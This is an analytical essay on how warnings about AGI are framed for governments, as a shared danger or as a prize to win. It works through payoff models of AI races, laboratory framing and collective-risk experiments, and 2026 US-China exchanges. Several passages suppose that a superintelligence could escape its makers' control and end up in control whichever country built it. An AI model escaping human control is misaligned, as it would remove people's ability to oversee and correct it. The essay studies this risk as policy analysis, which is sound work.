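# Common Danger or Prize to Be Won: How Warnings About AGI Are Framed for Governments

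## The two framings and what a message to a government can change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Neither has an agreed arrival date. AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that estimated dates have since quickly moved earlier, and a few writers hold that AGI is already here. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI and so speeds up the next round. That possibility suggests both that a country slightly ahead might pull far ahead and that the people building the technology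 might lose control of it.

A US official who speaks of "superintelligence" may now mean today's AI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. The order keeps the old statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives that definition alongside the technical one.

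Scientists, company heads and advisory commissions have tried to tell governments what AGI would mean for them. Some describe a danger to every country, while others describe a prize that a rival may take first. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were early to treat the choice of description as itself a risk. They worried that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for descriptions that would foster collaboration instead.

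### Rewording a fact and choosing a fact

Framing means choosing which features of an issue a message stresses, and so which considerations its audience weighs. The term covers two practices. One, which political scientists call equivalency framing, is describing the same facts in different words, such as in terms of gain or loss. If a safety agreement had a 90 per cent chance of averting a disaster, an adviser could tell a president that it offers a 90 per cent chance of safety, or that it leaves a 10 per cent chance of ruin. If the president decides differently under the two wordings, his reasoning is faulty.

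Emphasis framing, the other practice, selects among different facts. One adviser talks about systems that escape their makers' control, and another talks about Chinese laboratories. A president who changes his mind after hearing either has not necessarily made a mistake, since he may have learned something. Nearly all messages about AGI work this way, so findings about gain and loss wording apply to them only in part, and it matters whether the stressed facts are true. Both sets of facts can be true at once, because AGI might be dangerous to everybody and still very valuable to whoever gets it first.

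### Shared threat, strategic prize and hybrid

A shared-threat framing presents AGI as a danger to every country, with no winner. The best-known example is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists notable signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (the two most cited computer scientists), AI professors from Chinese universities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though Meta's leaders did not sign.

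The statement mentions no country and no policy measure. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called for "global action" and argued that states had already cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. On its own, though, the statement is compatible with more than one policy. A reader could accept every word and conclude that his own country should build the technology before a less careful one does. Several of the signatories were then running companies that were competing to build it.

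A strategic-prize framing stresses what a country gains by getting AGI first or loses if a rival does. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The news site MeriTalk reported that this was the commission's top recommendation.

In a hybrid framing, AGI is dangerous, so one's own side must lead to make it safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The leading country could use part of its lead to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Aschenbrenner agrees with people who warn of a common danger, but he favors much of the same policy as people who want to win, so a speaker's alarm about AGI is a poor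 guide to what they want a government to do.

### The claims inside a message

Governments can accept one part of a warning and reject the rest, so it helps to separate claims about how likely a catastrophe is, how much the winner gains, how bad it is if the rival wins, whether anyone can control the technology, and what should be done.

The 2023 statement says the risk should be a priority but doesn't say how likely it is. Expert opinion on the likelihood varies widely. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The kind of catastrophe also matters. Rendall and colleagues separate three dangers of an AI race: a rival may overtake, the competition may start a war, or humanity may lose control of AI. Being overtaken hurts only the country that falls behind, so an official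 who calls AGI "dangerous" with that in mind is delivering the strategic-prize message.

Claims about what the winner would gain range from the commercial to the military. The White House promised in its *AI Action Plan*, which concerns AI in general, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. A member of the US-China commission told Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, 2024). Some analysts think superintelligence might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles and so cancel its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures might defeat even a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase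 any lead. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also discusses whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands, which would make coming first worth much less.

A state could want nothing from AGI for itself and still dread a rival getting it. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have pointed to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind as the alternative. A higher estimate of the danger may not change their minds, though payoff models can calculate the point at which the danger would outweigh their fear of falling behind. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly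 on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home, so an American victory is less reassuring than it looks.

The framings probably differ most on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Two advisers could both put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and still recommend different policies. One thinks the danger comes from haste and that a careful developer with enough time could remove it, so he thinks a lead is worth having. The other thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, and her 20 per cent is the chance that one gets built. She sees no prize to win, because the system itself would end up in control whichever country built it.

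The last element of a warning is the recommendation. A warning may have none, like the 2023 sentence, and officials are then likely to fill the gap with whatever policy they already favoured. Other writers have proposed a worldwide moratorium, an international agency, joint safety research and much else. Some plans mix cooperation with exclusion. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes, would have member states regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly withhold essential inputs, especially chips, from states that stay outside.

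### Who hears the message

The four audiences that matter are leaders, the officials who advise them, the voting public and the rival government, which also hears what the others are told. Senders usually have one of them in mind. Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that his group released the 2023 statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. The statement's aim, according to the preamble DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to make severe risks easier to talk about. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without losing respectability. These goals concern domestic conversation, and a statement could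 meet all of them without bringing two governments any closer to an agreement.

Governments also do their own framing, and officials may hear and use a different message in private than in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces an account of this by Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios. They recalled that President Biden's senior aides spoke publicly about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but said in background conversations that they weighed every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. Voters may have other priorities. Hindustan Times cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 71 per cent of Americans preferred stricter guardrails on AI, and it describes Trump's change of name as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation.

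One exchange in September 2026 involved all of these audiences, and within three days a proposal addressed to American companies had become a dispute about China in which China took part. On Saturday Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay proposing that AI companies deliberately slow the growth of their systems' capabilities. On Sunday Trump answered that he did not want to cede America's edge over China and that winning would help deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On Monday he posted that "whoever wins AI, wins!", and Vice President Vance asked whether companies begging for regulation were offering a "Trojan horse". The same day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman rejected Trump's framing and warned against "fear-mongering" and "malicious competition". The sequence comes from Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims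 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*.

### Cooperative and racing responses

A cooperative response is restraint, meaning that a government holds back development or deployment, alone or by agreement, or a step that makes restraint easier. Agreeing to talk commits a government to little. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing did so in September 2026, when they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Sharing information is a larger commitment. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and confirmed a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Limits on conduct are the largest commitment. The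 nearest thing to such a limit is the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which restricts one use of AI but not the pace of development. Bessent described it after the two leaders met in Shenzhen (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

Racing means speeding up development, or cutting safety work, to get ahead of a rival. A crash programme like the one the commission proposed would count as racing. So would dropping safety rules to gain speed, the policy Senator Ted Cruz defended in 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects this and similar appeals, and treats the race narrative as a political tool against regulation. The definition includes the motive because a government may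 also deregulate to please its industry, without considering any rival.

Containment, which here means holding back a rival's rise by limiting its access to technology, is harder to classify. It slows the rival's development, but the rival is unlikely to see it as restraint. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections. Three days later Xi urged Trump to coordinate on AI safety, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rendall and colleagues take Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either, whatever its leaders say. A government's record is usually mixed, and its speeches are a weak measure of that record.

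### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence about what moves a government comes from past decisions whose internal records historians can read. The stakes were real, and the records may show which arguments officials weighed. But each case happened only once, and many things besides the message could have affected the decision. The cases closest to AGI concern nuclear and biological weapons, and the comparison is loose, because a president would give up far more by giving up AGI than by giving up a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon.

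Laboratory games come next because experimenters assign the wording at random, so they can tell what caused a difference, and players' choices usually affect how much money they receive. But most players are ordinary volunteers with small sums at risk, and unlike leaders they have no advisers to brief them and can't be voted out. Survey experiments also assign wording at random and can ask about AGI directly. They rank lower because respondents' answers have no consequences for them, and because public opinion is only one of the pressures on a leader. Formal models are not ranked because they don't record behaviour. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, for instance, concludes that a lagging state gambles on unsafe technology when the rivalry is bitter and the gap is small, but this result follows from the payoffs assumed in the model.

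Official reactions to recent warnings about AGI involve the right people and the right subject, but they are the weakest evidence of what a warning caused. Leaders speak for effect, they receive several messages at once, and the records of their deliberations remain closed. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, they agreed on the alert system for AI incidents. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Outsiders cannot yet tell which warning, if any, influenced either position.

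## How danger, prize and trust change a government's best choice

A government can fully accept a warning about AGI and still have good reason to race. Its best choice depends on how the danger compares with the prize and on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how these considerations interact. A small model with two states is enough to illustrate this, but its numbers are invented and do not measure anything about the United States or China.

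### A model with two states

Each state either races or restrains. If neither races, nothing changes and each gets zero. A state that wins the race to AGI gains V, and the other loses L. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the technology, causes each state a loss of D, and neither then gains V. The chance of catastrophe is c₁ if one state races, c₂ if both do, and zero if neither does. If both race, each wins half the time.

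These assumptions give the expected payoffs:

- Racing alone: (1 − c₁)V − c₁D
- Restraining against a racer: −(1 − c₁)L − c₁D
- Both racing: (1 − c₂)(V − L)/2 − c₂D

Suppose V and L are both 10 and D is 100, so a catastrophe is ten times as bad as losing the race. The table shows the payoffs for three estimates of the danger, and then for a larger prize.

| Chance of catastrophe (one races / both race) | Racing alone | Restraining against a racer | Both racing | Best choice |
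| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% / 10% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 15% / 20% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 | Do what the rival does |
| 15% / 30% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −30 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |
| 15% / 20%, with V = 30 | 10.5 | −23.5 | −12 | Race, whatever the rival does |

At catastrophe risks of 5 and 10 per cent, a state whose rival restrains gets 4.5 by racing and zero by restraining. If the rival races, it gets −10 by racing and −14.5 by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −10, although mutual restraint would give each of them zero. Both governments know that they are running a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe, but neither can improve its position by stopping alone.

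At 15 and 20 per cent the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to do the same, and racing if it does not. Racing alone now pays −6.5, compared with zero for mutual restraint. If the rival races, joining in pays −20 and restraint pays −23.5. If p is the chance that the rival shows restraint, restraint pays −23.5(1 − p) on average and racing pays −6.5p − 20(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice when p is above 35 per cent.

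Two heads of AI companies have described preferences of this kind. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement to slow down.

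At danger levels of 15 and 30 per cent, trust no longer affects a state's best choice. It is better off holding back even if it knows its rival is racing, because joining the race would double the chance of catastrophe.

### What a warning has to change

In the model, a warning can fail because it is too weak or because it is about the wrong thing. A state gains nothing by racing alone once c₁ is above V/(V + D), which is about 9 per cent when V is 10. If an adviser raises a president's estimate of c₁ from 5 to 8 per cent, the president's best choice stays the same. A further rise to 10 per cent would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Warnings could therefore have no effect on policy for a long time and then change it quite suddenly.

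When a rival is already racing, a government's best choice depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If c₁ is 15 per cent, staying out is better than joining in only when c₂ exceeds 23.5 per cent. A warning that competition makes developers careless raises c₂ relative to c₁, which gives a government a reason to stay out. A warning that nobody can control a superintelligence raises both. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were 50 per cent whether one state raced or two. Mutual restraint would then be much easier to reach, because a government would need only a 10 per cent chance that its rival would hold back for restraint to be the better choice. But a government that was sure its rival would race would still do better to join in, at −50 against −55, because it would have a chance of winning if there were no catastrophe.

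A larger prize can undo the effect of greater danger. In the stag hunt, raising the prize V from 10 to 30 lifts the payoff of racing alone from −6.5 to 10.5 and brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a speaker persuades a government that the risks are 15 and 20 per cent, where it had assumed 5 and 10, and also that winning is worth three times what it thought. The government will be more worried, but it will still race whatever its rival does, as it would have before. Speakers could easily have this effect by accident, because the power that makes a superintelligence dangerous also makes it look worth having.

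Fear of a rival's victory affects a government's choice differently from desire for its own. If L rises to 30 in the stag hunt while V stays at 10, racing alone is no more attractive than before, but being left behind is much worse. The government must then be 66 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, up from 35 per cent, for restraint to be its best choice. A government could sincerely say that it has no wish to dominate anyone and still race because it is only moderately confident in its rival's restraint.

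### When the two governments believe different things

Now suppose the two governments disagree about the danger, and only government A accepts the warning. A thinks the risks are 15 and 20 per cent, while B thinks they are 5 and 10. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, its best choice is to race as well, so the warning changes neither government's conduct even though A accepts it.

If A thinks the risks are 15 and 30 per cent, it restrains, and B races alone. On A's estimates, this halves the chance of catastrophe. But A then expects −23.5 while B, on its own estimates, expects to gain 4.5, and A's opposition parties would probably criticise the government for accepting that.

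A warning can fail even when it has convinced both governments, if neither knows that the other is convinced. Suppose both privately accept the 15 and 20 per cent figures, but each sees a 30 per cent chance that the other does. Each expects an unconvinced rival to race, so it puts the probability that its rival will show restraint at 30 per cent at most. That is below the 35 per cent needed to make restraint the better choice, so both race, although each would have held back if it had known that the other accepted the figures.

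Learning privately that the other government is convinced of the danger may not be enough. If Washington found out through its spies that Beijing was convinced, but knew that Beijing still had doubts about Washington, it would expect Beijing to race and would race too. This suggests that a public statement by both leaders could do more than a private briefing to each, because each would then know what the other had heard. It wouldn't remove either side's suspicion that the other was insincere.

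Fudenberg and Koh treat trust more formally. They model two firms, though they suggest in a footnote that the model may also fit states such as the United States and China. Both firms advance a technology, and every step carries some risk of a disaster that ends all profits for good. A firm can stop permanently, and its rival finds out after a delay. Each firm may be rational or a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh then look at the case in which a rational firm would like to stop as long as its rival does too.

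Trust here means belief that the rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no firm gains by departing alone) is a race that is certain to end in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and the chance that they do falls quickly as trust rises. The result probably also applies when a government doubts that its rival believes in the danger, because a government that dismissed the danger would behave much like the type that never stops.

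More surprisingly, they find that detecting a rival's stop faster can keep both firms from stopping. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, since the rival will soon see it and follow. But it also makes it more attractive to keep going until the rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. In one numerical example, a firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Speeding up detection first destroys the equilibrium in which both stop together. Detection then has to become about four times faster still before stopping first is worthwhile, and at the speeds in between, the firms race to disaster. Better monitoring is usually listed among the things that would make an AI agreement possible, but this result suggests that a modest improvement could make matters worse. The numbers depend on the parameters chosen for the model, though,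 and nobody knows what the corresponding values would be for two states.

### Races in which developers trade safety for speed

A state that races also chooses how carefully to race. That choice is central to an early model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which any number of teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

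A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In this model, risk rises with enmity and, in most cases, with the number of teams. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities can also increase the risk. For two teams at full enmity with μ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero when nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when everyone knows every team's. A team that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the two higher figures to about 19 and 23 per cent, which gives some support to messages that make a rival's success seem less terrible.

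Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, loosened the earlier model's assumption that the highest score wins for certain. In their model, two states compete and the better performer is only more likely to win, by an amount that depends on what they call decisiveness. A tiny lead settles the race when decisiveness is high, but when it is low, luck matters a great deal, so a state has little reason to give up safety for a small gain in speed. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

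Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart may compete less, but states that learn they are close may cut corners on safety. In this model, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. Strategic-prize messages commonly claim that a small lead in AGI would settle everything, and a government that believes this claim will take more risks in the model.

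The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the effect of poor information. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Washington built missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles against four Soviet ones. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Exaggerated claims about Soviet missiles had helped to start the sort of buildup that Khrushchev presumably hoped to discourage.

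Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the danger if it is unfounded. Their example was the excitement about language models, which they contrasted with forecasts that human-level AI was decades away. Experts have since forecast earlier dates, so the example looks weaker than it did in 2023. The general point still holds, but true reports of rapid progress could add to the danger too.

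The information in both models is about capability. All the players already agree on how dangerous the technology is, so neither model can directly show what happens when a warning persuades one state and not the other. Both also make it hard to represent the strongest shared-threat message. In their basic versions, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at full enmity, so they cannot represent a government that thinks extinction would be far worse than coming second.

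### Models in which stopping is an option

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a state's own interest. They set out the argument in four payoff tables, and they ask readers to pay attention only to the order of the numbers. The starting table is a prisoner's dilemma that represents the view they oppose:

| Step in the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Not racing against a racer |
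| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last line is a stag hunt.

The warning about danger alone does not remove the prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone still beats mutual restraint by 4 to 3, and joining a racer still beats standing aside by 1 to 0. The gains from cooperation and the doubts about the prize change the game. The table may understate the effect of danger, because it lowers only the payoff for mutual racing, though a lone racer could also cause a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's domination, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

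They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state's own racing affects its rival's decision. A government that sees the other side speeding up may conclude that it has to do the same, so forecasting a race can cause one. This matters for framing because a public message can influence the rival's choice, which is assumed to be fixed in a payoff table.

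Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard. Each either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. C can exceed 1, so a catastrophe can be far worse than losing.

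For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. A mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing while the other state races becomes worthwhile only when the ratio reaches about 8.9. Between these thresholds, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state's best choice is to match the other's. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so playing down the prize can partly substitute for playing up the danger.

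Uneven capabilities produce an outcome called Subversion, in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. By the paper's formulas, this happens, for example, when the front-runner would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Both states agree about the danger but act differently, because the front-runner can pause without giving up too much of its chance of winning, while the laggard's best hope of winning is to take the risk.

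In this model, a state that pauses can still win, so the "moratorium" resembles slow, careful development more than a ban. That makes it easier to accept than a policy under which nobody gets superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing the 2023 Bletchley summit, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks, and the safety institutes that followed. They conclude that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume if the other variables stay the same. But the US-China commission's call for a crash programme a year after Bletchley suggests that the perceived prize has not stayed the same.

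### Governments as single, calculating actors

All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues list this among their own limitations and give the example of American elections every four years, which reward short-term decisions that may go against the country's long-term interest. Suppose that, in the worked model's stag hunt at 15 and 20 per cent, a leader gives a catastrophe half its weight because it would probably come after he had left office. Racing alone then gives him a payoff of 1, so he is back in a prisoner's dilemma even though he believes the same facts as before.

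Officials may not share the same facts either. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders understand the uncertainty differently, even inside one government. A warning might persuade the scientists and never reach the planners. Whether it changed policy would then depend on which officials the leader listened to, and payoff tables don't include that. A government that wanted restraint would also need to control the companies developing AGI.

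People don't always weigh a risk on its merits, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that players responded to what their opponents had just done. Some of that is sensible strategy, since a player who is behind may need to take the risk to catch up, so the experiment is not clear evidence that players weren't calculating their best choice.

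The first atomic bomb is harder to explain with the models. Fear that Germany would build one first drove the project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war. A state that recalculated as its fears faded should have become more careful. Perhaps American leaders had found other reasons to want the bomb, or perhaps a large project with a deadline is hard to slow down once the original reason for hurrying is gone.

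## What laboratory games show about common danger and competitive labels

Experimenters can test whether people choose as the payoff models assume. They can rename a game without changing the payments, or keep the name and raise the danger, then compare how often players cooperate when real money is at stake.

### One game under two names

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had pairs of people play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers called it the "Community Game" for some pairs and the "Wall Street Game" for others, but kept the rules and payments the same. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name, according to the survey of label experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). People who tried to predict the players' choices expected the name to matter far less than it did. They also relied on the players'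 reputations, which did not predict who would cooperate.

But that gap comes from only 48 players, so its size is uncertain, and later experiments with more people mostly found smaller gaps. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) compared a "Community Game" with a "Stock Market Game" and found a gap of 18.5 points among 448 players. Columbus and colleagues found a gap of 10.7 points among 204 players in 2020. A few experiments found the opposite effect, including one with 52 players in which cooperation was 8.9 points lower under the Community name than under a banking one.

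The studies that compared a label with no label found no significant difference, so it's unclear whether the friendly name helps or the competitive name hurts. This matters for AGI because persuading officials to stop talking about a race is a different task from persuading them to talk about a common danger.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also describes a new experiment, run in Zurich with 188 people, that presented a game under four names: Community, Wall Street, Environment and plain "Game". Players in groups of four could each put up to 20 points into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so players got back 0.4 points for each point they gave. The name made no reliable difference in a single round. Over ten rounds with changing partners, players gave more under the Community name, while contributions under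 the Wall Street name fell steeply. A name may therefore have less effect on whether people start cooperating than on whether they continue after seeing others hold back.

### What the name changes

A game's name could make players want to cooperate, or it could make them expect the other player to cooperate. Ellingsen and colleagues tested which by removing the need to guess what the other player would do. In one version, only one of the two players had a choice. In another, the players moved in turn, so the second knew what the first had done. The effect of the name disappeared in both versions. A desire to cooperate should have remained, so the word "Community" seems to have worked by changing what players expected of each other.

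*Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) found that labels also had little effect on generosity in dictator games, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports a more surprising result: players gave more in a "Wall Street" game than in a "Community" game. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. So the same word can raise or lower cooperation, depending on what people think it will lead others to do.

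Expectations may not be the whole explanation. The Zurich researchers had measured beforehand how much each player cared about other people's payoffs. This concern seemed to guide contributions most under the Community name, and players apparently set it aside under the Wall Street name.

Still, if labels work mainly through expectations, a speech about common danger matters to a government largely as evidence of what its rival will do. Laboratory players can assume that their partner has read the same instructions, but a president briefed in private can't assume that the rival has heard the same message. A rival that calls for restraint may also have a great deal to gain, unlike the disinterested experimenter who labels the game.

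### A loss that hits the whole group

Unlike names, warnings about AGI carry information about how dangerous a choice is. The standard experiment on common danger comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the group collected less than €120, an average of €20 each, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept.

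The researchers varied only the chance of that loss. Half of the groups reached the target when the chance was 90 per cent, compared with one in ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

The payoffs help explain those results. A player in a group where everyone pays a fair share keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps €40 unless the loss strikes, so the average payoff is €4 when the chance of loss is 90 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Giving up was the better plan for the 10 per cent groups, and no warning about a shared danger should have changed their minds. The 90 per cent groups are more worrying because half of them failed, mostly by a small margin, even though success was worth five times as much to them as giving up.

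These percentages do not carry over to AGI, because cooperation depends on the expected loss compared with the cost of avoiding it. A student could lose at most €40, and avoiding that loss cost €20. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could still be enough to produce cooperation on AGI.

Milinski and Innocenti, in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, tested whether small early losses help groups avoid a large one. Some people hope that smaller accidents will persuade governments in a similar way. The experiment used 540 students in Nottingham, with 30 groups in each of three conditions. Every group needed £120 to avoid a 90 per cent chance of losing its savings. In two conditions, groups that were behind schedule at checkpoints along the way also lost money, either £1 a head each time or a sum that rose from £1 to £16. Contributions rose just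 before each checkpoint and then fell again. Groups that faced these losses reached the final target about as often as groups that did not.

Who was in the group mattered more. About 40 per cent of players paid less than their fair share and relied on others to make up the difference, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026). It was usually sensible for the rest to pay extra, since they would otherwise lose everything. The comparison with AGI is weakest here, because a generous player can cover a neighbour's missing £10, but one country's restraint can't make up for another building a system that nobody can control. For this reason, some groups of states would probably do worse than the students.

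Talking helped in several of these games, even when nothing said was binding. Tavoni and colleagues began one version with three rounds in which a computer made three players pay the maximum and three pay nothing. Groups that could not communicate roughly kept to that pattern. When players could announce what they intended to give, the rich ones, who had paid nothing, offered to make up the difference, the poor ones believed them, and many more groups succeeded. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better outcomes in another climate game when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, including in culturally mixed groups. These messages did not sway genuine free riders, but cooperative players held out longer when the group was behind.

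### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The students in Milinski's experiment knew exactly how much their group had to contribute to avoid the loss. In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when players are uncertain. Cooperation changed little when players didn't know how large the loss would be, but it collapsed when they didn't know how much the group had to contribute to avoid it.

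Their 2014 follow-up varied how wide the second sort of uncertainty was. Hurlstone, White and Newell describe the set-up in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). Groups of ten played a single round. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip anyone bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

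The table compares the results with what one more €1 chip was worth to the person buying it. That value is approximately the €0.05 payment plus €15 times the reduction in the chance of disaster, assuming the group's total is already inside the uncertain range.

| Chips needed | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it completes the total | 80% |
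| Between 145 and 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

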